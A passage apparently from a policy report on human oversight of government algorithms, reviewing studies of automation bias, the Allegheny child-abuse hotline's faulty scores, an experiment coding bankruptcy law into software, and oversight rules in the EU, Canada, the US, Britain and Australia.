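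If people accept too much advice from both sources, a comparison will show no difference between them, but a benefits agency will still issue wrong decisions. The agency needs to know how many wrong results its reviewers miss, which such a comparison doesn't measure.

The second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, and whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert again made no significant difference. In a benefits office, such selective acceptance could lead to discriminatory decisions even if the software's errors were spread equally across groups. Suppose a program wrongly flags 100 claimants from the majority and 100 from a minority, and reviewers clear 50 of the first group but only 30 of the second. The agency then falsely accuses 50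 people from the majority and 70 from the minority.

A third experiment, with Dutch civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective acceptance. It took place soon after the childcare benefits scandal, which may have made officials unusually careful about algorithms and ethnicity. By contrast, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites research on real bail decisions in which judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

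The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers prevent discrimination. About 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from software. They followed a discriminatory program as often as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not stop the discrimination. Their choices were less biased by gender with the fair program, though their own prejudices still affected them. Changing the program therefore helped more than having a person watch it. This makes sense because an overseer who considers one applicant at a time can hardly notice a pattern that appears only across hundreds.

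### A faulty score at a child-abuse hotline

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied a real agency that had shown its staff faulty scores, which could have led to children being harmed. Participants in an experiment, by contrast, know that nobody will suffer if they are wrong.

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, people phone a hotline to report suspected child abuse or neglect. A call worker decides whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing call workers a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records about the family. One model estimated the chance that the authorities would later remove a child from the home, and another estimated the chance of a further report. The software displayed the highest score that either model gave to any child in the case. If a child's removal score reached 18, the software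 also displayed a "mandatory screen-in" label, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to leave the report uninvestigated.

Some database queries behind the score wrongly returned zeros, so a family with a long history of contact with the child welfare service could appear to have little or none. The researchers later recalculated the scores with the right data. Most displayed scores were correct or close, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues analyzed 11,802 reports to compare what workers did in each case.

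| Reports | Share that workers sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| All those with the "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Those with the label only because of a miscalculation | 57% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score higher | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct score the same or lower | About 30% |

Workers did use the tool, and it changed which families they investigated. Before it arrived, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have earned the label under a correct calculation, and afterwards they investigated 71%. The share of all reports that they investigated stayed at about 45%, probably because the county investigated as many as it had staff for.

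Workers were also often right to disagree with the displayed score. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11–15, the county later provided services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, but to only 15% of the others. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, workers investigated high-risk families as often as when the screen showed the high-risk label.

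De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that people can recognise a machine's mistakes, but their figures have another possible explanation. A worker who formed her own view from the call and the family's records, without suspecting an error, would also have ended up closer to the correct score than to the faulty one, because a correctly working model would have used the same history. The explanation makes no difference to the child, but it matters to anyone designing a review. If workers did this, reviewers need a way to form their own views before the score determines the outcome, and training them to distrust the software may achieve little.

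### The weaker half of the result

The hotline workers were much better at catching cases that the score had rated too low than at dismissing cases it had rated too high. When scores were too high, a clear difference appeared only in the top group, where the workers investigated 66% of all labelled reports and 57% of those that should not have had the label. This caution is understandable in child protection, because an unnecessary visit does less harm than leaving a child in danger.

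A false debt is the equivalent of a score that is too high. The Allegheny figures for exaggerated scores are therefore the relevant ones for the earlier example, in which software flagged 1,800 claims correctly and 4,900 wrongly, a precision of 27%. Workers let 57% of the mistaken labels stand. They investigated about 71% of the reports that deserved the label, whatever score the screen displayed. If benefit officers did the same:

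wrong flags that remain: 4,900 × 57% = 2,793

right flags that remain: 1,800 × 71% = 1,278

precision after review = 1,278 ÷ (1,278 + 2,793) = 31%

Review would spare 2,107 people a false accusation, but it would raise precision by only four percentage points, because officers would also drop 522 real overpayments. The earlier guess, which assumed officers would drop no real overpayments, was 42%.

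The rates come from a very different decision, so 31% is only an illustration. A call worker may have a good reason not to investigate a correctly labelled report, such as a recent visit to the same family, whereas an overpayment either happened or didn't. Officers with payslips might do far better. There is also evidence from other settings that people correct exaggerated results. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland, where human errors had produced wrong recommendations. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, and were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too lenient for violent offences.

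The workers apparently rejected many wrong scores without discovering the fault that produced them. They could overrule the software on each report, but they saw only the final score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers might have found the fault if the tool had displayed the facts behind the score. Many overridden low scores for families with long histories would also have been a good clue.

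### Why these workers could disagree

Allegheny's call workers had listened to the call, and they could open the records the software used and had time to look at them. They had also done the job before the score existed, so they knew how to read the raw data. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but they could not vary the conditions one at a time, so their data don't show which mattered most.

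One of these conditions was missing in some of the failures described earlier. HMRC's temporary workers lacked the experience to interpret payroll records, and the Dutch officers who checked childcare claims did not know the reasons for a score. Experience may also be lost over time, as Bainbridge feared for plant operators. The hotline study cannot show how well workers hired after August 2016 would do, because they may never have learned to judge a report without a number beside it.

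Laboratory research supports some of the same conditions. In the studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review, people relied on software too much when the task was complex or time was short, and less when they expected to answer to others for the result. Seeing a program repeat the same mistake also made them trust it less. An officer who has four minutes for each case and never hears about appeals works under nearly all the conditions that encourage over-reliance.

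Call workers had to persuade a supervisor before they could override the "mandatory" label, yet workers and supervisors together overrode it in about a third of cases. This suggests that requiring a second signature need not stop people from overriding software if the supervisor is willing to listen.

Overrides can also make decisions worse. Statistical models usually forecast human behaviour better than people do, and De-Arteaga and colleagues report that people who receive a model's prediction still tend to do worse than the model alone. In some experiments, people knowingly gave up accuracy to keep some control over the result. "Algorithm aversion", the opposite of automation bias, is the tendency to stop using a program after seeing it make mistakes, even if it makes fewer than the user does.

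The studies disagree partly because they concern different tasks. Researchers have found too much deference mostly in diagnosis, where someone could find the right answer, such as whether an engine has failed, and too little mostly in forecasts, such as whether a defendant will appear in court. The hotline's score was a forecast, but a debt is closer to a diagnosis because what a person earned in a particular fortnight is a matter of fact. Officers who check debts may defer more than the call workers did, so the Allegheny result may be too optimistic for them.

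But the same difference makes an override safer in a debt case. An officer who cancels a debt because a payslip contradicts it is correcting a fact, while one who clears a high-risk claim because the claimant sounded honest on the phone is replacing the model's forecast with her own. An agency could reasonably give staff wide freedom to correct facts but ask for reasons before they override a forecast.

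### Later work on the same hotline

*Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) cites a later study of the Allegheny tool, which found that the tool's recommendations were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding them. De-Arteaga and colleagues had found that introducing the tool did not clearly widen or narrow racial differences. Both findings can be right, because the first compares workers' decisions with the tool's recommendations, and the second compares them with the decisions workers made before they had the tool.

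In another study that Saxena and Guha cite, call workers received very little information about how the tool worked. They thought it was unreliable and clearly wanted feedback, so they turned learning about it into a game among colleagues.

Saxena and Guha spent two years observing a child welfare agency. Caseworkers with limited time and resources had to collect information about families for the algorithms, then do extra "repair work" when the tools disrupted decisions or administration. An agency that relies on staff to catch the software's errors therefore adds to their workload, even if the software budget doesn't account for the extra work. One simple tool led to better results for families, but the agency had to invest heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

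The Allegheny tool displayed only a number. A language model could now give the worker a written summary of the family's file, which might weaken the habit of checking the original records that seems to have protected children there. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw that even a plain list of the facts behind a score could either expose the missing history or lead workers to trust the list and stop opening the original records. A fluent summary probably makes the second outcome more likely, because it reads just as smoothly when a family's past reports have dropped out of the data.

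### Fifteen teams and one bankruptcy law

A better rule saves more people than a better reviewer does, as calculated earlier, so it matters a great deal whether programmers can write the rule correctly. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Code-ifying the Law* by asking 15 small teams to turn part of American bankruptcy law into software. Nine teams had one or two computer scientists and no lawyer. The other six paired a computer scientist with an advanced law student who had professional legal experience. The trials took place in 2021, and each team had up to five hours.

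Bankruptcy normally cancels a person's debts, but the law excludes some. The extract covered debts from fraud, debts for child support or alimony, and the duty to repay money received as an educational benefit. The last can still be cancelled if repaying it would cause "undue hardship". Each team had to build a web page that asked users about their situation and predicted whether the law applied to them.

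When a person has several kinds of debt, courts consider each one separately, so this part of the task has an undisputed answer. Escher and colleagues checked whether the tools did the same by running invented debtors through every path. Only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice, one from the nine teams without a lawyer and one from the six teams with a lawyer.

Several teams of computer scientists misread the list of exceptions as a chain of conditions. They believed someone who owed money because of fraud could escape the debt by taking out a student loan. Two participants noticed that this seemed wrong but thought the text said so. Others believed that anyone who had ever paid child support was barred from bankruptcy altogether.

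A third kind of fault, which was easy to miss, was that some tools stopped asking questions once the user mentioned child support. Suppose a woman owes child support and must also repay a $3,000 student grant. The tool correctly shows that bankruptcy will not cancel the child support, but it ends before she can learn that bankruptcy might cancel the $3,000 debt.

Simple tests would not have found this fault. Three kinds of debt can occur in eight combinations:

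2 × 2 × 2 = 8

Testing each debt by itself, and then a user with no debts, covers four of the eight combinations. The tool passes all four tests because the wrong advice appears only in the other four combinations. A benefit rule with ten such conditions has 1,024 combinations, and testing it the same way covers 11.

"Undue hardship" was a different problem because judges disagree about it. Most American appeal courts use a test named after the *Brunner* case, which requires the debtor to show that repayment would leave her below a "minimal" standard of living, that this is likely to last, and that she has tried in good faith to repay. The other courts use a more lenient test that weighs all her circumstances.

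None of the nine computer science teams recognised the phrase "undue hardship" as ambiguous. Six asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship and left them to work out what it meant. Two copied a definition from disability law, although it was about employers. One left the exception out, so its tool treated all student debt as impossible to cancel. Three of the nine teams found the *Brunner* test in their searches but did not use it.

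The law students knew the law was less strict, but they believed that software needs sharp categories, so five of the six mixed teams replaced the judges' vague language with stricter rules. Several used the federal poverty line in place of a "minimal" standard of living, though courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. One tool asked users whether they would be unable to afford "food, water, or minimal basic necessities". Judges allow debtors somewhat more than that, including a television or a pet. The law student on the sixth team refused to let the software decide and sent users to a lawyer.

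This suggests that benefit software could also become too strict without any minister demanding savings. A well-meaning lawyer may choose the harsher reading because it is easier to specify. Five teams and one phrase are too few to establish a general tendency, and Escher and colleagues leave the question for further research.

### Why the teams did not notice

The computer scientists thought the task was easy. They spent a median of about seven minutes researching the law, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. When they tested their tools, they looked for bugs, meaning places where the program did something they had not intended. This kind of testing does not catch a misreading of the law that the program carries out as intended.

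In the mixed teams, the lawyers interpreted and the computer scientists programmed. The lawyers first explained the law aloud, and when that failed, five of the six teams turned to an outline, a flowchart or something similar. These documents reduced misquotation, but they often didn't specify what should happen to a person with two kinds of debt (one flowchart ended at fraud), so the programmer had to guess.

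Teams also gave the documents more authority than they deserved. Some programmers followed a written instruction even after the lawyer had corrected it aloud. When a law student pointed out that a tool skipped a question, his partner replied that any problem must be in the outline. The student could not express the change in terms of the outline, and the team left the tool as it was.

In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing. Most of these students thought of testing as technical work and accepted a partner's assurance that everything was fine. One team found an error, ran the program again with slightly different answers, saw no error and submitted the program.

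The computer scientists were more confident in the tool than the law students were. Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 were willing to let court clerks record its output as the official result of a case. None of the six law students would allow this, though four would have put the tool on a website that gives legal advice. Two of the computer scientists who refused had spent a long time discussing the law with their partners.

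One of those two belonged to the only mixed team that got the structure right. Its law student read passages from court decisions aloud, asked what each file of code did, and eventually wrote instructions in a form close to code. The successful team without a lawyer had argued about what the law meant until one partner looked it up and convinced the other. In both teams, the partners had checked each other's understanding of the same thing.

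### What the 15 tools can and cannot establish

Escher and colleagues conclude that adding a lawyer did not lower the error rate, but the study had too few teams to establish this. One success in six teams gives a 95% confidence interval for the true success rate of below 1% to 64%. The evidence for a high overall failure rate is stronger, since two successes in 15 teams make it unlikely that similar teams would succeed much more than 40% of the time.

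The teams differed from government IT departments in that the participants were students or recent graduates, worked remotely for a few hours, and were not required to follow professional testing standards. Escher and colleagues say the setting most resembles charities and weekend programming contests, and warn against applying the results to large, well-funded projects.

The researchers found the faults quite easily. They wrote out a set of debtors, decided what the law required for each, and ran every one through the tool. Their evidence therefore doesn't support their claim that nobody can know in advance whether a translation of a law into code will be reliable. A team that ran the same test before release would have found the child support fault in an afternoon. The teams lacked someone who could both work out the right answers and see that the harder combinations needed testing.

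*Catala* (2021), a paper that introduces a programming language for legal texts, reports that French agencies have lawyers write a detailed specification and programmers write the code from it, often without ever going back to the statute. The specification has the same role as the flowchart in the experiment and can fail in the same way. The paper proposes that lawyers and programmers work side by side on a shared document that contains both the statute and the code. Escher's mixed teams suggest that putting lawyers and programmers in the same meeting is not enough, but most of those teams divided the work instead of sharing it, so they did not really test the proposal.

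Caseworkers in a Dutch city assess claims for welfare benefits with the help of Avola, a contractor-built program that applies coded legal rules. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* reports that legal experts validate the rules, a step that half of the mixed teams skipped, and that the caseworker makes the decision. The study was about the city's public register of algorithms, so it doesn't establish how many errors the experts catch. Its participants, who included ombudsmen and civil society groups, still identified wrongful refusals of benefit as a hazard, which they could not have done from the register alone.

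A language model could now draft a tool like those in the experiment within minutes, and might be more likely than the computer scientists to use the *Brunner* test. It would not fix an incomplete flowchart unless someone also gave it the statute. Its measured error rate would depend heavily on the test cases. A tool that fails on every debtor with two or more debts scores 100% if the examiners try only simple cases, and 50% if they try all eight combinations. An agency assessing whether a model can encode a benefit rule should therefore check which combinations of circumstances the test covers before looking at the score.

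### The pressures of a real caseload

The participants in the Dutch experiments lost nothing by rejecting a prediction, and the students who coded the bankruptcy law had no release date or savings target. Real agencies under such pressures won't necessarily do worse, and in some ways they might do better. A delivery agency has months to test its software, and thousands of complaints can reveal a fault that no student would find in five hours, although Robodebt's managers had such complaints and still kept using income averaging.

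Allegheny's workers did face real consequences, and they handled the errors fairly well. But the county investigated about 45% of hotline reports both before and after it introduced the score, so a worker who overrode the software to dismiss one report left room for another, with no loss to the county. In an agency that has promised to recover a certain amount of money, every cancelled debt moves it further from the target, and a supervisor who must approve the cancellation knows this. None of these studies tested whether reviewers still disagree with the software when doing so sets their agency back.

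## What oversight rules demand, and whether agencies follow them

Many laws and manuals require a person to check what government software produces, or allow automation only if a person makes the final decision. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) compared the requirements in 41 such documents with research on how people use algorithms.

### Forty-one policies

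Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, searched for recent laws on AI and privacy, followed up on academic and press coverage, and gathered manuals and court rulings on American risk scores. Of the 41 documents, 23 were laws or bills, eight were guidance, and ten concerned risk scores used in criminal justice or at the Allegheny child-abuse hotline.

He sorted the documents by their main principle. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does. Fourteen emphasize that staff must be free to depart from the software's result. The other seven require human input to be "meaningful", as Washington State's law on facial recognition does. Ten of the 14 documents about staff discretion concern the American risk scores, so these counts don't show how common each approach is worldwide.

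Green thinks all three approaches fail. An agency can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by having a clerk click "approve". Twelve of the laws with this restriction let people ask for human review after the decision, but they have to know they have this right, and the harm continues while they wait.

Letting reviewers overrule an algorithm helps only if they do so in the right cases. Green cites London police officers who judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they actually were, and American judges who often detained defendants the software had recommended releasing. None of the documents that require "meaningful" input defines it, but they suggest that a reviewer must have the authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and routinely weigh all the other information. Green considers each of these either very hard to achieve or unlikely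 to improve decisions.

He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when the software produces a particular result. His criticism therefore applies to overrides, but not to audits of a whole system or the authority to stop it.

### How a reviewer can excuse a faulty system

Green's second objection is that an oversight rule can make a bad system acceptable. The supreme courts of Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in criminal sentencing on the grounds that judges could still decide how much weight to give them. The company behind COMPAS, one of these scores, conceded that the score could be wrong and encouraged staff to override it. Allegheny County expected its hotline score to have "few, if any, unintended adverse effects" because workers would use their discretion.

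These statements shift responsibility for errors onto the staff who use the software. If critics find that only 27% of an agency's fraud flags are correct, the agency can reply that an officer approves every notice, and leave the flagging rule unchanged. An officer who approves a false debt then becomes what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure.

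A recent New Zealand law shows how oversight can help to justify more automation. Parliament passed the bill on automated benefit decisions in May 2026. The government announced that the bill also strengthened requirements to manage bias, ensure transparency and "maintain appropriate human oversight". It did not explain in the announcement what an overseer must be able to do for oversight to be appropriate. Limiting automation to decisions that need no discretion, as promised, is probably a stronger protection, because an official can check such a decision against a clear answer.

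Green proposes what he calls institutional oversight, which would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision, that it improves on what people do without it, and that any proposed human review works in practice. Green says agencies should not use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or is untrustworthy, even with human review. The agency would have to make its justification public, and it could not start using the algorithm until the proposal had passed a democratic review.

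### What a weak reviewer is still worth

Green measures human reviewers against the protection that lawmakers promised, but an agency has to compare those reviewers with whatever it would use instead. Even an officer who catches few errors limits how fast a fault can spread, as the officers who checked files before Robodebt did. Lawyers can also question the officer under oath about what she did.

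Much of Green's evidence concerns forecasts, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Reviewers may do better with debts, which they can verify with a payslip. Green also acknowledges that Allegheny's staff overrode many of the tool's errors, although he thinks most research finds that reviewers tend not to correct such errors.

His own proposal could also become a formality. A published justification for Robodebt might have exposed the fault in its method, but the officials who kept income averaging out of the Cabinet paper would also have written the justification.

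This favours rules that specify what the person overseeing the process can see and do, not rules that merely require a person somewhere in it.

### Four rulebooks compared

An overseer needs information, enough time, a way to override the system and, for faults that affect many people, access to someone with the authority to stop it. Most of the failures described so far involved systems that followed fixed rules, so a law that covers only machine learning would not have applied to them, however well it protected the overseer.

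| Rule | Covers fixed rules? | Information for the overseer | Minimum time | Override | Authority to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Mostly not | The maker must design for it | None | Yes | A stop function; the agency must suspend a dangerous system |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Yes | Training and documents, depending on impact | None | A person decides at the two highest impact levels | No named holder |
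| US memorandum M-25-21 | No | Training for operators | None | Human intervention suited to the use | The agency must stop a system that breaks the rules |
| UK data protection law | Yes | Not specified | None | After the decision, if the person asks | None |

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 treats AI as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 14 requires the maker to design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reverse a result and interrupt the whole process. Under Article 26, the agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the agency has reason to think the system endangers people's rights, it must suspend the system and inform the maker and the regulator.

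Article 27 comes closest to Green's proposal. Before first using a system, a public body must assess the risks to fundamental rights, describe its oversight arrangements and plan what it will do if people are harmed. It must then notify a regulator, but it does not need approval or have to show that its reviewers catch errors.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply.

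A more lasting weakness is the Act's definition of AI. It covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the preamble excludes those that only follow rules written by people. The Act would probably have covered the Dutch risk model, which was trained on past applications. It would not have covered the all-or-nothing recovery rule, which did the worst damage, Robodebt's averaging, or Australia's automatic payment cancellations.

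The GDPR does apply to fixed rules, and a later court ruling has narrowed the loophole that Green described. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if whoever receives the score relies on it heavily. A bank cannot escape the restriction just by having an employee confirm a decision that was effectively based on the score. The same reasoning should apply to a benefits agency, but the ruling does not give the employee in either case any better information.

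Canada's directive covers federal software that assists or replaces human judgement, whatever the technology. Agencies fill in a questionnaire that places a system at one of four impact levels. At the two lower levels, the software may decide alone. In the 2021 version that Green quotes, decisions at the two higher levels "cannot be made without having specific human intervention points", and a person must make the final decision.

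The agency that wants the system answers the questionnaire, and the levels depend partly on whether harm is reversible. A debt can be refunded, so an agency might place a debt system at a lower level and leave out the human. But the directive also requires scheduled checks that outcomes comply with the law. Done properly, such checks would have given Australian officials a regular chance to notice that "must" had become "may" in the section on cancelling payments.

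Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House's budget office in April 2025, sets rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI. Agencies must test the AI, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and offer a way to appeal. They must stop using a system that doesn't comply, unless the agency's chief AI officer grants a waiver. The rules probably apply to the software used in Medicare's WISeR programme. They do not cover software that only follows rules people wrote, or systems that states run, so Michigan's fraud software would have been exempt for both reasons. The Computer Matching Act of 1988 is more useful for benefits in one respect, because it applies to ordinary data matches.

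Britain loosened its rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced a general restriction on solely automated decisions with a general permission, except for decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. An agency that makes such a decision must tell the people affected and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for human intervention. These safeguards don't apply if the decision had "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means.

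Families who lost Child Benefit in 2025 would have gained little from the safeguards. HMRC could argue that the safeguards did not apply because its staff, not software, had suspended the payments. Even if they had applied, families could have asked for human intervention only after their payments had stopped.

None of the four rulebooks sets a minimum time for a review. An agency can therefore appoint a trained officer with a working override and give her far more cases than she can check properly. The EU's requirement of "necessary support" could include enough time, but a regulator or court would have to interpret it that way.

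### Australia's unfinished framework

In July 2023, the Robodebt inquiry recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. Under it, people would have a clear way to seek review, agency websites would explain the process in plain language, and agencies would make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The inquiry also recommended that the government consider creating or expanding a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions, including their technical side.

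The government accepted both in November 2023, and its progress on them has been slow.

| Measure | Latest recorded position |
|---|---|
| General framework from the Attorney-General's Department | In preparation; no date for a draft (November 2026) |
| Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill | Before the House of Representatives (November 2026) |
| Law allowing computers to make "evaluative determinations" in disability insurance | Signed on 20 August 2026 |
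| Duty to disclose significant automated decisions in privacy policies | Takes effect on 10 December 2026 |

Public consultation on the framework closed in January 2025. A year later the department was still developing it, according to iTnews' *OAIC calls on federal agencies to be transparent on ADM use*. In July 2026 the government named five priorities for AI safety and assigned the Attorney-General to lead work on the framework, iTnews reported. The department was already largely responsible for that work. In November the department had still not announced when a draft would appear, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a report from Australia by the Vietnamese news agency outlet Tin Tức TTXVN.

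The delay also affects the employment department's Digital Protections Framework, which the department had postponed to match the general one.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), a parliamentary tracking page, gives the fullest outline of it, though the page's summary is machine-written and may contain errors. According to the summary, the bill would require a risk assessment before automation, an explanation for people affected, an override in high-risk systems and a public register. It would also let the Commonwealth Ombudsman review and audit systems, which would largely carry out the inquiry's second recommendation. The summary does not mention a power to halt a system. Bills from independents seldom become law without government support.

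### A computer that exercises discretion

Chaney's bill would generally prohibit agencies from automating discretionary judgements. Three weeks before she introduced it, Parliament had passed a law that moves the other way.

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) funds support for Australians with lasting disabilities. Its new law passed on 19 August 2026, according to the scheme's official website (NDIS, 2026). As drafted, the bill let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which the government's explanatory document, quoted by iTnews, defines as decisions in which someone exercises a discretion, makes an evaluative judgement or forms a state of mind. Weisenberger (2026) wrote in *Robodebt encore?*, after the vote, that the bill gives decision-making powers to a computer program. The provision therefore seems to have survived, though she may not have traced every amendment.

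Software that follows fixed rules can take into account only the circumstances its designers thought of, so it is hard to see how it could exercise a discretion. The Ombudsman found the automatic cancellations of job seekers' payments unlawful because nobody had exercised the discretion in the Act. Under a law that treats the computer's output as an exercise of discretion, an agency could argue that the discretion had been exercised. A court might still reject that argument, for example if the program had left out something the law required it to take into account.

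Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, warned that automated NDIS decisions would be harder to review. Weisenberger, whose article is openly hostile to the law, writes that it removes the right of appeal. Santow's claim is more cautious, and the difference matters greatly to someone who receives a wrong decision. Weisenberger's article also mentions denials about automation. The agency may not use its power to automate, and coded criteria could treat similar people more consistently than human planners do.

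According to the scheme's website, the new law will also require participants to keep records for three years, and they may have to repay funding if they cannot show they used it correctly. Telling people this in advance is fairer than Robodebt's unexpected demands for old payslips, but participants still bear the burden of proof. If the agency later automates these checks, a missing receipt could lead to a debt before any official has looked at what the person bought.

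### Checking 23 agencies from their websites

Australia's Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to describe their powers that affect the public and to publish the rules and procedures they use to make decisions, as Mondaq's *Automated decision‑making and public reporting* explains. In October 2025 the Information Commissioner's office tested how well agencies do this for automated decisions.

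Its staff chose 23 federal agencies that legislation authorises to use automated decision-making. They read the agencies' websites, their statements about AI and the pages they publish under the Act. The desk review covered what an interested member of the public could find.

All 23 agencies had published the general information the Act requires, but only four disclosed that they used automation to make decisions. Another nine mentioned automated decision-making without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on when and how it automates decisions.

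The four were the tax office, Services Australia, the veterans' affairs department and the health department. The reviewers found evidence elsewhere that two others used it. The public could not identify the remaining 17 agencies, or 74%, as users.

IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports the main result as "only 17 per cent of Australian Government agencies" disclosing their use. That is too broad, because the review covered only agencies with legal authority to automate. It also can't be read as a rate of compliance, since an agency may have the authority and not use it. If all 23 use automation, the share that disclose it is:

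4 ÷ 23 = 17%

If the only users are the six for which there is evidence, it is:

4 ÷ 6 = 67%

The true share is somewhere between these figures, and a desk review cannot narrow the range. The finding about policies is more certain, because even the agencies that admitted using automation had not published a policy.

In one case in the review, a regulator said in its AI statement that it did not use AI without human oversight, yet software was calculating the fees in its online portal. The statement may have been true, since a fee calculator need not involve AI, but someone who read it would probably conclude that a person checked every charge. The Commissioner therefore recommended that agencies disclose every type of automation, not only AI, list the decisions involved, and give examples that people can understand.

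From 10 December 2026, a new duty will require privacy policies to disclose when a program uses personal information to make, or substantially help to make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. *When The Machine Decides* (2026), a guide by the law firm Piper Alderman, explains that the duty applies to federal agencies as well as businesses, including when an outside company runs the software. Covering outside companies is useful for benefit systems because vendors maintain so much of the code. But a general notice in a privacy policy won't help a person find out why she has a particular debt.

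### What registers leave out

Some governments keep a public register of algorithms, which should be easier to check than dozens of websites. Britain's central government departments have had to publish records of certain algorithmic tools since 2024. By January 2025 the register held 33 records, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). More have followed, but nobody can tell how complete a register is without also counting the systems in use.

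The Netherlands Court of Audit (2024) did this in *Focus on AI in central government*. It asked 70 public organisations which AI systems they had, and they reported 433. Only about 5% of them appeared in the national register:

433 × 5% ≈ 22 systems

Many of the omissions broke no rule, because registration was not yet a legal duty and some of the systems were experiments. The court relied on what organisations told it, so it may have missed some systems. It asked only about AI and did not try to count ordinary rule-based software.

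Asking agencies directly seems to reveal much more than reading what they publish. The New South Wales survey mentioned at the beginning found 136 automated systems, even though most departments and agencies did not reply.

*Computer Says No*, published on 5 November 2026 by the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent Australian research organisation, recommends compulsory audits, a public list of automated systems and an independent body that can inspect them. It warns that people may not know whether an algorithm made a decision about them. Its main example is the aged care assessment tool. Tin Tức TTXVN says the tool was found to regularly underestimate people's needs. The Ombudsman's findings don't go that far, because he did not measure how often the tool's results were wrong. The case for inspection doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because without inspection nobody outside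 the department can find out the error rate.

### When the documents are in order

An agency can do well in a document review even if it performs badly in practice. The health department was among the four that disclosed automation in October 2025. A year later the Ombudsman criticised it for the secrecy of its aged care tool. Services Australia, another of the four, published technical information online about three types of automation, but it had also unlawfully cancelled job seekers' payments for more than two years. The commissioner's staff had asked whether agencies disclosed automation, and correctly found that these two did.

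Documents can also describe safeguards that never came into use. Australia's Fraud Fusion Taskforce, led jointly by Services Australia and the disability insurance agency, looks for fraud in government payments. In a 2024 memorandum, its members planned an ethics and human oversight framework with a register of assessed risks. By September 2025 officials considered the framework too difficult to implement, and the next month they replaced it with an ethics guide, according to IBTimes UK's *Australian Government Agencies Shared Citizens' Bank, Welfare, and Tax Data*. Gabrielle Josling, an independent researcher, told the national auditor that the change had removed requirements for defined assessments and reviews.

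The same report shows that agencies can lose track of their own data. The taskforce's intelligence operation uses software from the American company Palantir, among other tools. Neither the tax office nor Centrelink knew whether information they had supplied had gone into it. Even if both agencies published all their own rules, a recipient still couldn't find out what the taskforce's analysts had done with her file.

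An auditor would learn more from records of daily work. She could compare the time stamps on a sample of decisions with the number of pages the officer had to read. She could also check how often each officer overrode the software and whether anyone reported the reasons to the people who maintain it. In Michigan, the software's logs, not the agency's published rules, cast doubt on the claim that examiners had decided the fraud cases.

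## Governance designs and what trials of them show

Reviewing old logs uncovers faults only after people have lost money. Agencies can find some faults earlier by placing safeguards at stages from the wording of the rule to the last appeal. The table lists eight safeguards in roughly the order they apply.

| Safeguard | Who acts | Information they need | Weakness it repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register linking each legal duty to code and tests | Lawyers and programmers | The Act, the code and the test results | Staff lack the information to recognise a fault |
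| Joint sign-off when law or code changes | A lawyer, the policy owner and an engineer | The change and every test it affects | Each knows only part of the rule |
| Held sample | Officers from outside the team that built the program | The complete file for each sampled case | Nobody checks decisions before they go out |
| Override with recorded reasons | The caseworker | The facts behind the result | Officials see an error but cannot change the result |
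| Appeals and complaints counted by rule | Review staff, who report to the rule's owner | Outcomes sorted by the rule in dispute | People who know of a fault cannot reach anyone able to correct it |
| Duty to disclose defects | The vendor | Faults found at any of its customers | The agency cannot see into the product |
| Authority to stop | One named senior official | Sample results, counts by rule, vendor reports | People who know of a fault have no power to halt the system |
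| Outside audit | An independent body | Code, data and logs | The agency's own checkers share its mistakes |

These safeguards depend on one another. A sample can reveal a fault, but the letters will still go out unless someone has the authority to hold them.

### Tying each rule to the law

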